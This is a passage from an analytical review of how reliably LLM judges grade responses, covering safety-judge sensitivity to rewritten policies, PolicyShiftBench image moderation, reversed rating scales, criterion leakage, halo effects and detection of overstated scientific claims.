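| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
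| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, the excess over all three certified rewrites is statistically significant. Gemini's figures leave out 153 of its 735 comparisons because the software couldn't read its replies. Counting each of those as a changed verdict would raise its excess from 7.6 points to 26.6.

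Moving the exception had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and this result held up. When the researchers ran the experiment again later, the excess was 5.7 points for Claude Haiku and 9.5 for DeepSeek. Gemini's 10.4 points for a change of syntax, the largest figure in the table, fell to 2.1. (The companies may have updated their models in the meantime.)

Moving the exception to the front arguably changes the policy a little, since the original clause only forbids unauthorized sharing, while the new version also declares authorized sharing acceptable. That might explain a move toward "safe", but it can't explain why DeepSeek changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on a record in which an agent had republished an article from a public health website. People had labelled the agent's behavior safe, as had DeepSeek in all three runs of the original policy and again after the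 syntax rewrite. With the exception at the front, DeepSeek's explanation described the public article as private information shared without verified authorization. Weng and colleagues suggest that putting authorization first made the judge look for it everywhere. This is plausible, though the only evidence for it is the judge's own explanation.

Adding labels with no bearing on the rules, such as a version number and a review date, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. These rates include rerun noise, but 35 of the 43 changes among the four smaller judges went from "safe" to "unsafe", and noise alone would probably be less one-sided. Perhaps the labels made the policy look more official and therefore stricter.

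### Are the two reactions of comparable strength?

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real changes and to meaningless rewrites with "comparable strength" and can't tell the two apart. If we add the rerun disagreement back to the rewrites to make the figures comparable, the certified rewrites changed 4% to 9% of verdicts, while the switch from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71%. The switch had 4 to 11 times the effect, depending on the judge, and at least 3 times the effect of the certified rewrite that affected each judge most.

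The direction of the verdict changes also differed. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed after the switch went from "unsafe" to "safe". Weng and colleagues write that GPT-5.6-sol separates the two kinds of edit substantially better than the smaller judges do.

The claim is closer to the truth for small changes of meaning. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9 points for Claude Haiku and 6.1 for Gemini, about the same as the certified rewrites did, and −2.5 for DeepSeek. The switch was a far bigger edit, since it changed the wording of all six rules and also told the judge what to do when in doubt. A judge could easily notice an edit that large and still miss a change of one verb.

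However, a small effect may be correct, and nobody worked out how many verdicts the weaker verb should have changed. Emptying a stranger's bank account is unsafe whether the policy says agents "must not" or "should avoid" doing it. The annotators also thought that almost a third of the rewrites intended to change the meaning had not changed it.

The switch has a similar gap, because we know which direction verdicts should move but not what the verdict on each record should be. ASSEBench gives some indication, since each record has two human labels, one made under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if its two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. If the judges' two policies matched the two human standards, a perfect judge would change its verdict on every ambiguous record and on no clear ones.

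| Judge | Clear records that flipped (of 150) | Ambiguous records that flipped (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 102 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 25 |

Overall, the judges changed 47% of their verdicts on clear records and 58% on ambiguous ones, a small difference that almost disappears for Claude Haiku. A changed verdict on a clear record isn't necessarily an error, because the human labellers had followed different instructions from the policies the judges read. Almost all the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", but the same would happen with a judge that noticed only that one policy had a strict tone and the other a relaxed one. The judges clearly reacted to the change of policy, but this experiment can't show whether they applied the new threshold to the right records.

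### Did GPT-5.6-sol really show no excess?

GPT-5.6-sol's excess of −0.8 points would mean that it changed its verdicts slightly less often when the policy was rewritten than when it was identical. The likely reason is that Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict of three runs as a record's starting point but measure rerun disagreement between single runs. A majority verdict is steadier than a single run's verdict, so a new run will disagree with it less often.

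Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" on 90% of runs for some record. Two single runs disagree with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

The majority of three runs is "unsafe" with probability 0.972, so a new run disagrees with that majority with probability

0.972 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.9 ≈ 12%

If a rewrite has no effect on this record, the subtraction gives 12 − 18 = −6 points, so a harmful rewrite that added 6 points would appear to have no effect.

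The problem is greatest for the two GPT models, because their verdicts vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.6-sol changed about 5.5% of its verdicts after certified rewrites. If the comparison was with the majority verdict, noise alone would change between 3.2% and 6.3% of verdicts, so the true excess could be as high as about 2 points. That would still be small, and smaller than the excess for three of the other four judges. The same correction could raise GPT-5.4-mini's excess from 1.1 points to about 4. There is some evidence for this in a separate test in the paper, where GPT-5.4-mini's odds of a changed verdict were 2.4 times higher after a rewrite than on a rerun.

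### A score that mostly measures something else

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score from 0 to 1, on which GPT-5.6-sol gets only 0.54, or "fragile". The formula is

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U])

E is the excess flip rate over the three certified rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of flips after the strict-to-lenient switch that went in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips after rewrites that both occurred on clear records and followed a certified rewrite. Weng and colleagues call these unreasonable flips.

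For GPT-5.6-sol, E is 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so

score = 1 − 5 × [0 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.31] = 1 − 0.465 = 0.535

This judge lost almost half of the available score, entirely because of U, even though it had no measured excess and all its flips after the switch were in the right direction.

U is a poor basis for such a large penalty because it includes rerun noise. Three of the five rewrites were certified, and two thirds of the ASSEBench records in a sample of this kind were clear. If a judge's flips were pure noise, scattered evenly over records and rewrites, the share that counted as unreasonable would be

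3/5 × 2/3 = 40%

For GPT-5.6-sol, 31% of flips fell on clear records and certified rewrites, slightly less than if the flips were scattered at random. This gives little reason to think the model is especially weak on those cases.

U is also a share, so it doesn't depend on the number of flips. A judge whose flips were all evenly scattered noise would score 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.40, whether it changed one verdict in ten or one in a thousand. U accounts for about 87% to 90% of the deduction for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek.

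The mix of records in each judge's sample also affects the score. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench records were clear, compared with two thirds of Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek's. Evenly scattered noise would therefore give GPT-5.4-mini a U of 30% instead of 40%, which improves its final score by 0.15. This can't be its only advantage, because it also had the lowest U in a later test that used the same records for every judge.

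That later test used a second policy, based on ASSEBench's list of risky behaviors. The table compares the test with the first experiment and its repeat. Gemini's excess excludes its unreadable replies, and the range for its score shows how much those replies could affect the score.

| Judge | First policy: excess / score | Same policy, later: excess / score | Second policy: excess / score |
|---|---|---|---|
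| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 / 0.70 | 1.9 / 0.73 | 6.1 / 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 / 0.47 | 2.8 / 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 / 0.28 | 4.0 / 0.48 | 4.3 / 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 / 0.03–0.41 | 3.2 / 0.14–0.43 | 1.9 / 0.45–0.65 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four under the first policy and the largest under the second. A developer therefore has to test candidate judges on the policy they will enforce, as Weng and colleagues also recommend, rather than pick the steadiest one from someone else's results. The score can also be misleading. DeepSeek's score more than doubled from one column to the next, although its verdicts became only slightly more sensitive to harmless rewrites.

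The paper also reports a more useful figure, the excess flip rate on clear records alone, where two different human standards gave the same answer. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. Harmless rewording therefore changes a few verdicts in a hundred on these records.

### The same image under two policies

The strict-to-lenient switch lacked a correct verdict for each case. PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark by Song and colleagues, supplies one. It covers seven kinds of risk, including nudity, violence and privacy, and gives each several policies for different settings. One privacy policy, for a social network, allows recognizable faces and license plates but forbids bank cards. Another, for street-view maps, forbids all three, so a selfie should pass the first policy and fail the second. A third, for an identity check, blocks every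 image that does not show an identity document or bank card.

Three models described what was in each image, and a program then labeled the image by applying the rules to the description that most of them agreed on. The labels therefore depend on the descriptions being correct, but not on anyone's reading of the policy. People who judged a sample of the images without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so a perfect score may not be attainable.

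The benchmark has 2,000 test items but only 265 images, because most images appear under several policies. On its main measure, a model gets credit only if it judges the same image correctly under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A model that always gives the same verdict therefore scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

Ordinary measures such as F1 can hide a complete failure on such pairs. A filter that blocks everything has an F1 of 67% on a test where half the items are violations. One specialized filter, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had an F1 of 59.2% but got only 3.2% of pairs right.

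A model can get a pair wrong because it ignored the change of policy or because it misread the image or a rule. A rough way to separate these causes is to square the model's accuracy on single items, as with GPT-5's results on Multi-Crit, and compare the result with its score on pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on single items | Accuracy squared | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 55% | 50.6% |
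| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 46% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 39% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 33% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 28% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a specialized filter | 51.4% | 26% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.4 got about as many pairs right as expected from its accuracy. It made many mistakes, but there is little sign that it kept the same verdict on an image when the policy changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14 points below its expected figure and the last two models more than 20 points below theirs, which suggests that these three models often gave the same verdict under both policies. The expected figures are approximate because they assume that a model is equally good at passing and blocking images.

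The Qwen2.5-VL model with 72 billion parameters did far better than the one with 7 billion, but still got barely more pairs right than random guessing would. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason first raised the share of pairs it got right from 18.6% to 29.8%, but each decision took about 13 seconds instead of a tenth of a second, which is too slow for many filters.

### What training improved

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the task, which raised its score on pairs from 4.8% to 72.1%. Their method had two stages. In the first, the model learned from images with correct verdicts while the order and labels of the policies kept changing, so that it couldn't rely on a rule's position. In the second, it saw the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that permits it. The training penalty for each such pair was

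penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

where s is the model's score for answering that the image breaks a rule, and m is a required margin. The penalty disappears only when the score is higher under the blocking policy by at least m. A model that reacts to the image alone gives both policies the same score and always pays the full penalty.

With the first stage alone, the model got 83.1% of pairs right on familiar policies and 57.5% on policies it had never seen. The second stage raised accuracy on unseen policies to 70.4% but lowered it on familiar ones to 73.8%. This is probably a good trade for a developer who expects the rules to change.

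Shuffling the policies raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its score on unseen pairs by 9.7, compared with first-stage training that kept the policies' order and labels fixed. Only the paired training shows the model the same image with a different right answer. When the researchers kept the second-stage examples but dropped the penalty on pairs, average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, so the extra data alone did not cause the improvement.

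PolicyShiftBench includes no rewordings that preserve a policy's meaning, so these scores measure only sensitivity to policy changes. A filter trained to react strongly to such changes might also react to differences in wording. Testing for this would require certified rewrites like those of Weng and colleagues.

### When 1 means excellent

Numbers are another part of a rubric that a tester can change without changing its meaning. If 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor, the tester can reverse the scale so that 1 means excellent. A judge that follows the descriptions should then give 1 where it used to give 5. Kim and colleagues tried this on seven judges and five benchmarks. They convert each score on the reversed scale back with

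converted score = (lowest + highest) − score

which is 6 − score on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compare two rates of exact agreement:

drop = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

The drop is thus the excess flip rate applied to scores. It was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and exactly zero in the other, GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench. In 30 combinations it exceeded 2 percentage points, which Kim and colleagues treat as the smallest drop that matters in practice. In 25 of those 30, the confidence interval was also entirely above zero.

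The effect of subtracting rerun disagreement is easiest to see on SummEval's news summaries.

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed agree | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | about 4 points |

Out of 1,000 scores, Gemma changes about 23 when it repeats the task and 192 when the scale is reversed, while GPT-5.4 changes 138 and 181. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement is therefore ordinary inconsistency, while most of Gemma's comes from the reversed scale. The middle column alone doesn't show this difference, and the two judges look equally good there. Which one is preferable depends on the use, because Gemma is more repeatable when the scale stays the same, but GPT-5.4 is less affected by the scale's direction.

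Larger models weren't reliably better. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had a bigger drop than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks. The kind of criterion seemed to matter more. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest drop when they scored whether a summary agreed with its source, and their largest when they scored coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest drop on agreement with the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check a criterion against something definite.

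Part of the drop may occur because the reversed scale is harder to use, since scales on which 1 is best are less common. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed 90.2% of the time across two normal runs and 86.6% across two reversed runs, so its reversed scores were noisier. But scores from a normal and a reversed run agreed only 65.0% of the time, so the extra noise explains just a small part of the difference.

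The measure counts how many scores changed, not how far they moved, so a change from 4 to 3 counts the same as one from 5 to 1. The changes usually mattered little for a team that only ranks systems. On SummEval, reversing the scale changed most judges' rankings barely more than a rerun did, although it changed GPT-4o-mini's ranking more.

### Averaging both directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose scoring everything twice, once in each direction, then converting the reversed score and averaging the two. In theory this can remove a bias completely. Suppose a judge's bias toward high numbers always adds 1 point to its score. A summary that deserves a 3 gets a 4 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it also deserves a 3 and gets a 4, which converts to 2. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, the right score.

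A different fault would make averaging harmful. If the judge sometimes scores as if the scale weren't reversed, an excellent summary gets a 5 both times. The second 5 converts to 1, so the average is 3, although the normal score of 5 was already right. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on why reversing the scale affects the judge, and we can't tell that from the size of the drop.

Averaging usually helped a little. On the two benchmarks with human scores, it improved the correlation with those scores for 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On the three benchmarks where one response is known to be better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, stayed the same in two and fell in two. For example, Gemma's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 81.6% to 84.4%.

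But these comparisons are between an average of two runs and a single run, and averaging any two runs reduces noise and allows half points, which break ties. To separate these benefits from the effect of mixing directions, Kim and colleagues compared three averages for the four judges with downloadable weights: two normal runs, two reversed runs, and one of each. The mixed average was not clearly better than both of the others in any of the 20 combinations.

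Gemma's results on RewardBench show why both comparisons are necessary. The mixed average beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but beat two reversed runs by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The reversed scale worked better there, so the gain over normal runs is not evidence that opposite errors cancelled out. Averaging both directions is still reasonable for a team that can run the judge twice and has no reason to prefer one scale, since the result no longer depends on an arbitrary decision. A team that wants only higher accuracy may get as much from running the same prompt twice.

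### Other scales and longer prompts

Changing a scale's numbers without reversing their order can also affect scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted all the ratings to the 1 to 7 scale and compared them with human ratings. For toxicity, changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points.

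Most of that came from the scale that runs from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated sentences as too toxic by an average of 0.31 points. Without it, the largest shift was 0.29 points. The judges probably read zero as "no toxicity", although on this scale it is the midpoint and −3 is the harmless end. A harmless sentence rated 0 converts to 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, when it should be 1. If a judge made this 3-point mistake on one sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3. The same scale caused no special trouble for sentiment, where zero does mean neutral. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem for toxicity, so a developer can largely avoid it by describing what each number means.

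Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the official answer in front of them. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on prompt length, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At that accuracy a judge makes about 21 errors, so the number of wrongly accepted answers fell from roughly 17 to 11.

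Unlike the shortest prompt, the longest one told the judge to check the reasoning and to reject an answer that contained a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. This changed the rule as well as the wording, and the judge should accept fewer answers under the stricter rule. The experiment used the same labels for every prompt, so it can't show how many of the additional rejections were correct under the new rule.

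## What happens when one property of the graded response is changed?

A tester can also keep the judge's instructions fixed and damage one property of the response. Suppose a judge grades the blood pressure reply from the first section on two criteria, whether it names a specific starting dose and whether its tone is polite. Deleting "12.5 mg" should change the verdict on the dose from yes to no, but not the verdict on tone. If the verdict on tone changes too, damage to one property has affected the verdict on another.

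Editing the dose criterion can't reveal this, because it shows only whether the verdict on the dose follows that criterion. Bagaria and colleagues did vary the reply, but their judge graded each pair of replies on one criterion only. To find leakage, the tester has to grade every damaged response on every criterion and fill in a table of average drops in score:

drop(j, k) = average over responses x of [J(x, cₖ) − J(eⱼ(x), cₖ)]

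where eⱼ is the edit and cₖ the criterion. The drop should be large where the edit damages something the criterion covers, and zero everywhere else. Criteria can overlap, so the tester has to decide beforehand which ones each edit should affect. Bad grammar should lower a score for grammar, for example, and also one for fluency if the rubric defines fluency to include grammar.

### Eighteen kinds of damage

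Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, filled in such a table for 18 edits and 11 common criteria of text quality. They arranged the criteria in a tree, in which grammaticality is part of fluency, which is part of readability, which is part of overall quality. An edit should lower the score for the criterion it targets and for the broader ones that contain it.

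The study used 18 damaged versions of each of 1,000 short texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables). Simple rules produced four kinds of damage, such as misspelled words, and GPT-4 wrote the other 14. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained for grading. Each prompt asked the judge for a short analysis of the text on one criterion, then a score from 1 to 5. Human annotators compared damaged and original versions of four texts, and their majority view matched the expected effect for 94% of the combinations of damage type and criterion.

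In one of the original summaries, Josh wants to buy a tablet. His friend Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple and says a Samsung would be cheaper. One edit puts the verbs in the wrong form, as in "Josh want to buying a tablet". Another contradicts the source by having Brian call Apple the best brand and warn Josh against Samsung, but the sentences are still grammatical. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores on nine of the 11 criteria fell after each kind of edit.

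| Criterion | Wrong verbs: expected | Wrong verbs: drop | Contradictions: expected | Contradictions: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Fall | 2.97 | No change | 2.78 |
| Fluency | Fall | 2.43 | No change | 2.80 |
| Readability | Fall | 2.28 | No change | 2.95 |
| Coherence | No change | 0.98 | No change | 2.91 |
| Simplicity | No change | 1.00 | No change | 2.54 |
| Non-contradiction | No change | 0.97 | Fall | 3.68 |
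| Faithfulness to the source | No change | 0.56 | Fall | 3.49 |
| Adequacy | No change | 0.60 | Fall | 3.18 |
| Overall quality | Fall | 1.30 | Fall | 3.09 |

Wrong verbs mainly lowered the scores for grammaticality, fluency and readability. They also lowered the scores that should have stayed the same, but by much less. Contradictions lowered the scores on every criterion. GPT-3.5 took almost as many points off grammaticality for false facts as for wrong verbs. The original texts had scored about 5 on every criterion, so texts with false facts but sound grammar scored only about 2.2 for grammaticality.

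Other kinds of damage barely changed even the scores they should have lowered. Putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence score by 0.15 points, slightly less than it lowered the fluency score. Deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11 points.

GPT-4 detected damage relevant to a criterion more often than GPT-3.5, but it was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus did worst on both measures and barely distinguished between the criteria. These models date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how much a flaw on one criterion affects a current judge's scores on the others.

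Other criteria in the prompt can't explain why the judges penalized unrelated faults, because each call had only one criterion. Hu and colleagues also ran the judges with an empty criterion and found the same sensitivity to grammar and contradictions. The judges apparently penalize these faults by default. Telling them to consider only the stated criterion produced only slight, unstable improvements. Having them list the relevant faults first, or check their own evaluation afterwards, didn't reliably solve the problem either.

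The prompt may have made the leak from contradictions easier because it included the source text even for criteria about the writing alone. A judge that saw only the summary couldn't have known that Brian's opinion of Apple was false. A developer can block this particular leak by leaving out the source when the criterion doesn't need it.

Leakage also changes how much each criterion counts in training. Suppose a developer gives grammaticality a weight of 0.8 and non-contradiction a weight of 0.2. Contradictions should lower the reward by 0.2 × 3.68 ≈ 0.7. With GPT-3.5's scores, they lower it by

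0.8 × 2.78 + 0.2 × 3.68 ≈ 3.0

so false facts cost about four times as much as the developer intended. That might be welcome in this case, but the developer didn't choose it and couldn't see it in the weights.

### Halo in newer judges

Chehbouni and colleagues describe this kind of confusion as a problem of discriminant validity, which requires that scores for different qualities be able to differ. Newer studies look for the confusion in correlations between scores, which are easier to collect than edited responses but harder to interpret. For example, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a single quality score to each response and finds that it explains 73% to 85% of the information that pairs of criterion verdicts share. A halo effect would produce this result, but so would responses that are good or bad in most respects.

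Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tries to separate halo from essay quality. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five competencies. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to remove whatever essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty could explain, and measured halo as the average correlation between what remained of the five scores. Halo ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.22.

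People show halo too. On two sets of English essays that trained raters had scored on the same traits, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and 0.37. The human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on one set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. But when the statistical model included only the human raters, their halo ranged from 0 to 0.26. Because the results depend so much on the calculation, they don't show whether judges or people have more halo, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

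The measure also can't distinguish halo from real links between particular competencies. Students who organize an argument well may also connect their sentences better than other students of the same general ability. The tablet summaries don't have this problem because the same text appears with and without the false facts, so a general tendency for accurate texts to be more grammatical can't explain the drop.

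### Does one criterion per call help?

Scoring each criterion in a separate call should reduce halo. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheap judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Part of that improvement may come from random variation between runs. The judges ran at temperature 0.7, so a judge might be harsher on one run than on the next. When a single call produces all five scores, a harsh run lowers them together, which makes them correlate. With separate calls, this random harshness varies independently for each score, so the correlation would fall even if the judge's general impression of the essay affected each score as much as before.

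*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two methods on nine sets of human-graded responses, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. Judging the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion per call changed more verdicts than a rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. (The two methods ran eight days apart, so an update to a model could account for some of this.)

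The changes didn't make the verdicts more accurate overall. Of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, the whole rubric was more accurate in 13, separate calls were more accurate in 11, and three were tied. Only two differences remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. In both, the whole rubric was more accurate by about 6 points on essays by people learning English. Luna and Gemini graded those essays far too harshly with separate calls and somewhat less harshly with the whole rubric, so the gain may have little to do with halo.

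Separate calls could reduce halo without improving accuracy because a general impression is often a good guide. Suppose that 90 of 100 essays are either good in both grammar and organization or bad in both. A judge that grades grammar by looking at organization is right on those 90. If a tester damages only the grammar of the good essays, the judge misses every change. A judge can therefore be accurate on ordinary responses despite leakage that a response edit would expose.

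Judging each criterion in a separate call is probably worthwhile when someone will use the individual scores, for example to tell a student what to improve. With Luna and Gemini, this cost about 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once, although it required almost five times as many requests. Separate calls don't guarantee separate judgments. The judges in the 2024 experiment saw one criterion at a time, and changing one property of a response still affected their scores on other criteria.

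### Wider claims and more certain claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice errors that are much smaller and harder to spot than a summary's reversal of its source. They used the edits described earlier, which make a scientific claim go further than its evidence. Some edits widen what the claim covers, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others keep the coverage the same but make the claim more certain, for example by deleting "may" or adding that the improvement is substantial and consistent. Both kinds of edit should change the verdict, because the evidence no longer supports the whole claim.

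(The paper's own illustration of a wider claim also drops "may", so it changes both properties. The procedure for building the test was meant to reject such edits.)

Seven small or inexpensive judges graded claims from four domains, with cutoffs that kept every judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher. The last two columns show sensitivity to each kind of edit.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity, wider claims | Sensitivity, more certain claims |
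|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.968 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Average sensitivity over both kinds of edit was 0.319, meaning that the judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of harmful edits. They changed them after only 5.5% of harmless edits, so they did respond to meaning, but they missed about two thirds of the harmful edits, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 44%.

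The test can count a miss even when the judge's grade moves in the right direction. Suppose the cutoff is 2.75 and a judge lowers its grade from 4 to 3 when "may" is removed from a claim. Both grades are above the cutoff, so the verdict doesn't change. Comparing the grades directly, as in the experiment with the tablet summaries, would show how often this happens.

Every judge was more sensitive to wider claims than to more certain ones, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average difference was 0.121. Chen and colleagues had predicted 0.33 and had committed in advance to treating their hypothesis as refuted if the difference was below 0.10 or not statistically significant. The effect therefore passed their test but was much smaller than they expected.

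Resampling the original sentences, with all their edits, gave a 95% interval for the difference of 0.052 to 0.189. Shuffling the labels "wider" and "more certain" among the edits produced a difference as large as the observed one in fewer than 2 of 1,000 shuffles. The difference was 0.125 on the 217 edits where all three annotators had agreed, so disputed edits don't explain it.

These checks treat the choice of edits as settled, but there were only seven types.

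| Edit | Claim becomes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Wider | 0.445 |
| Extension to a neighboring domain | Wider | 0.445 |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Wider | 0.358 |
| Larger population | Wider | 0.299 |
| Conditions removed | More certain | 0.379 |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | More certain | 0.235 |
| Hedge removed ("may") | More certain | 0.210 |

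There are 35 ways to divide the seven types into a group of four and a group of three. Five of them, including the actual division, give a difference in average sensitivity at least as large as the actual one. The evidence is therefore strong for these particular edits but weaker for the general rule that judges overlook certainty more than coverage.

Removing a condition also seems to be in the wrong group. If a method worked during droughts and the edited claim omits the droughts, the claim now covers more situations. Moving that edit to the other group would raise the difference to about 0.16. The clearest result is that judges were worst at noticing lost hedges and added intensifiers. The difficulty of noticing a missing word can't fully explain this, because an added "substantially" is on the page.

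A model used to build the test had the same weakness. It checked that each edit kept the facts the same and also recorded whether the edited sentence claimed more than the original. It marked 24.1% of the edits meant to widen claims as claiming more, and 8.8% of those meant to make claims more certain. An early version of the procedure required this model's approval for each edit, and the model rejected all 12 of the otherwise valid edits that made claims more certain. It noted each change but classed it as unimportant. Keeping that rule would have removed the edits that are hardest for judges.

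The paper's abstract also states that prompting a model for accuracy affects coverage and certainty in opposite directions, but this is a prediction that the researchers didn't test.

### Changing only one property

An edit to a response rarely changes just one property. Adding a hedge such as "in some cases" also makes the sentence longer, and a judge may react to the length. Some apparent leakage may even be correct scoring. One of the edits to the tablet summaries adds invented details, such as Brian's long experience of reviewing gadgets. This edit lowered GPT-3.5's score for simplicity by 1.10 points, although neither the researchers nor the annotators expected any effect. But the edited example has three extra phrases in three sentences, so it is harder to read.

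One remedy is to vary the two properties separately. Take these invented scores for how confident a claim sounds:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Hedge | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The long claim with a hedge scores 0.5 lower than the short claim without one. But at either length, the hedge lowers the score by 1.0. The first comparison understates the hedge's effect by half because this judge gives longer claims higher scores.

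A longer version that claims nothing new is hard to write. Chen and colleagues had to drop both of their controls of this kind, for the reasons given earlier. Their remaining controls altered only formatting, style or word order, which changed 2.9%, 5.3% and 8.4% of verdicts. The judges therefore weren't reacting to just any rewrite, but these controls can't rule out an effect of length.

The researchers therefore examined length in other ways. They had limited each edit's change in length to about 10%, and the typical change was almost the same for wider claims (5.0%) and more certain ones (5.3%). But wider claims tended to be longer than the original, and more certain claims shorter. Judges gave longer sentences slightly better grades, which would make them less likely to fault a lengthened claim. The difference in sensitivity also appeared both among edits that lengthened the sentence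 (0.149) and among those that shortened it (0.073).

Length is therefore an unlikely explanation. The paper goes further and calls 0.121 a lower bound, which I think is too strong. A weak correlation between length and grade across different sentences may differ from the effect of lengthening one sentence, and the edits may have had other side effects.

Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting a text twice cancels side effects that occur in every rewrite. It does not cancel the change in length caused by adding or removing a hedge, so a tester still has to control length separately, for example by replacing "clearly" with "possibly" instead of adding a word.

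The worst leakage in the tablet experiment was in GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores, which fell by 2.78 points on average after GPT-4 edited the texts to include contradictions. This drop must come almost entirely from the contradictions, not from GPT-4's rewriting. GPT-4 also wrote the edits that shortened the texts by leaving out information, and after those the average grammaticality score rose by 0.05. If rewriting alone had made the grammar look worse, that score should have fallen too.

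## What does passing or failing such a test establish?

A counterfactual test covers a limited number of responses and edits, but people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that a judge follows its rubric. How well the test supports that conclusion depends on which edits the judge handled correctly and what else could have produced the same verdicts.

### A ladder of claims

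The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest. For each of the first four, it gives an imaginary judge of which that claim is true but the next is not. The criterion is "the reply names a specific starting dose".

| Claim | A judge that gets no further |
|---|---|
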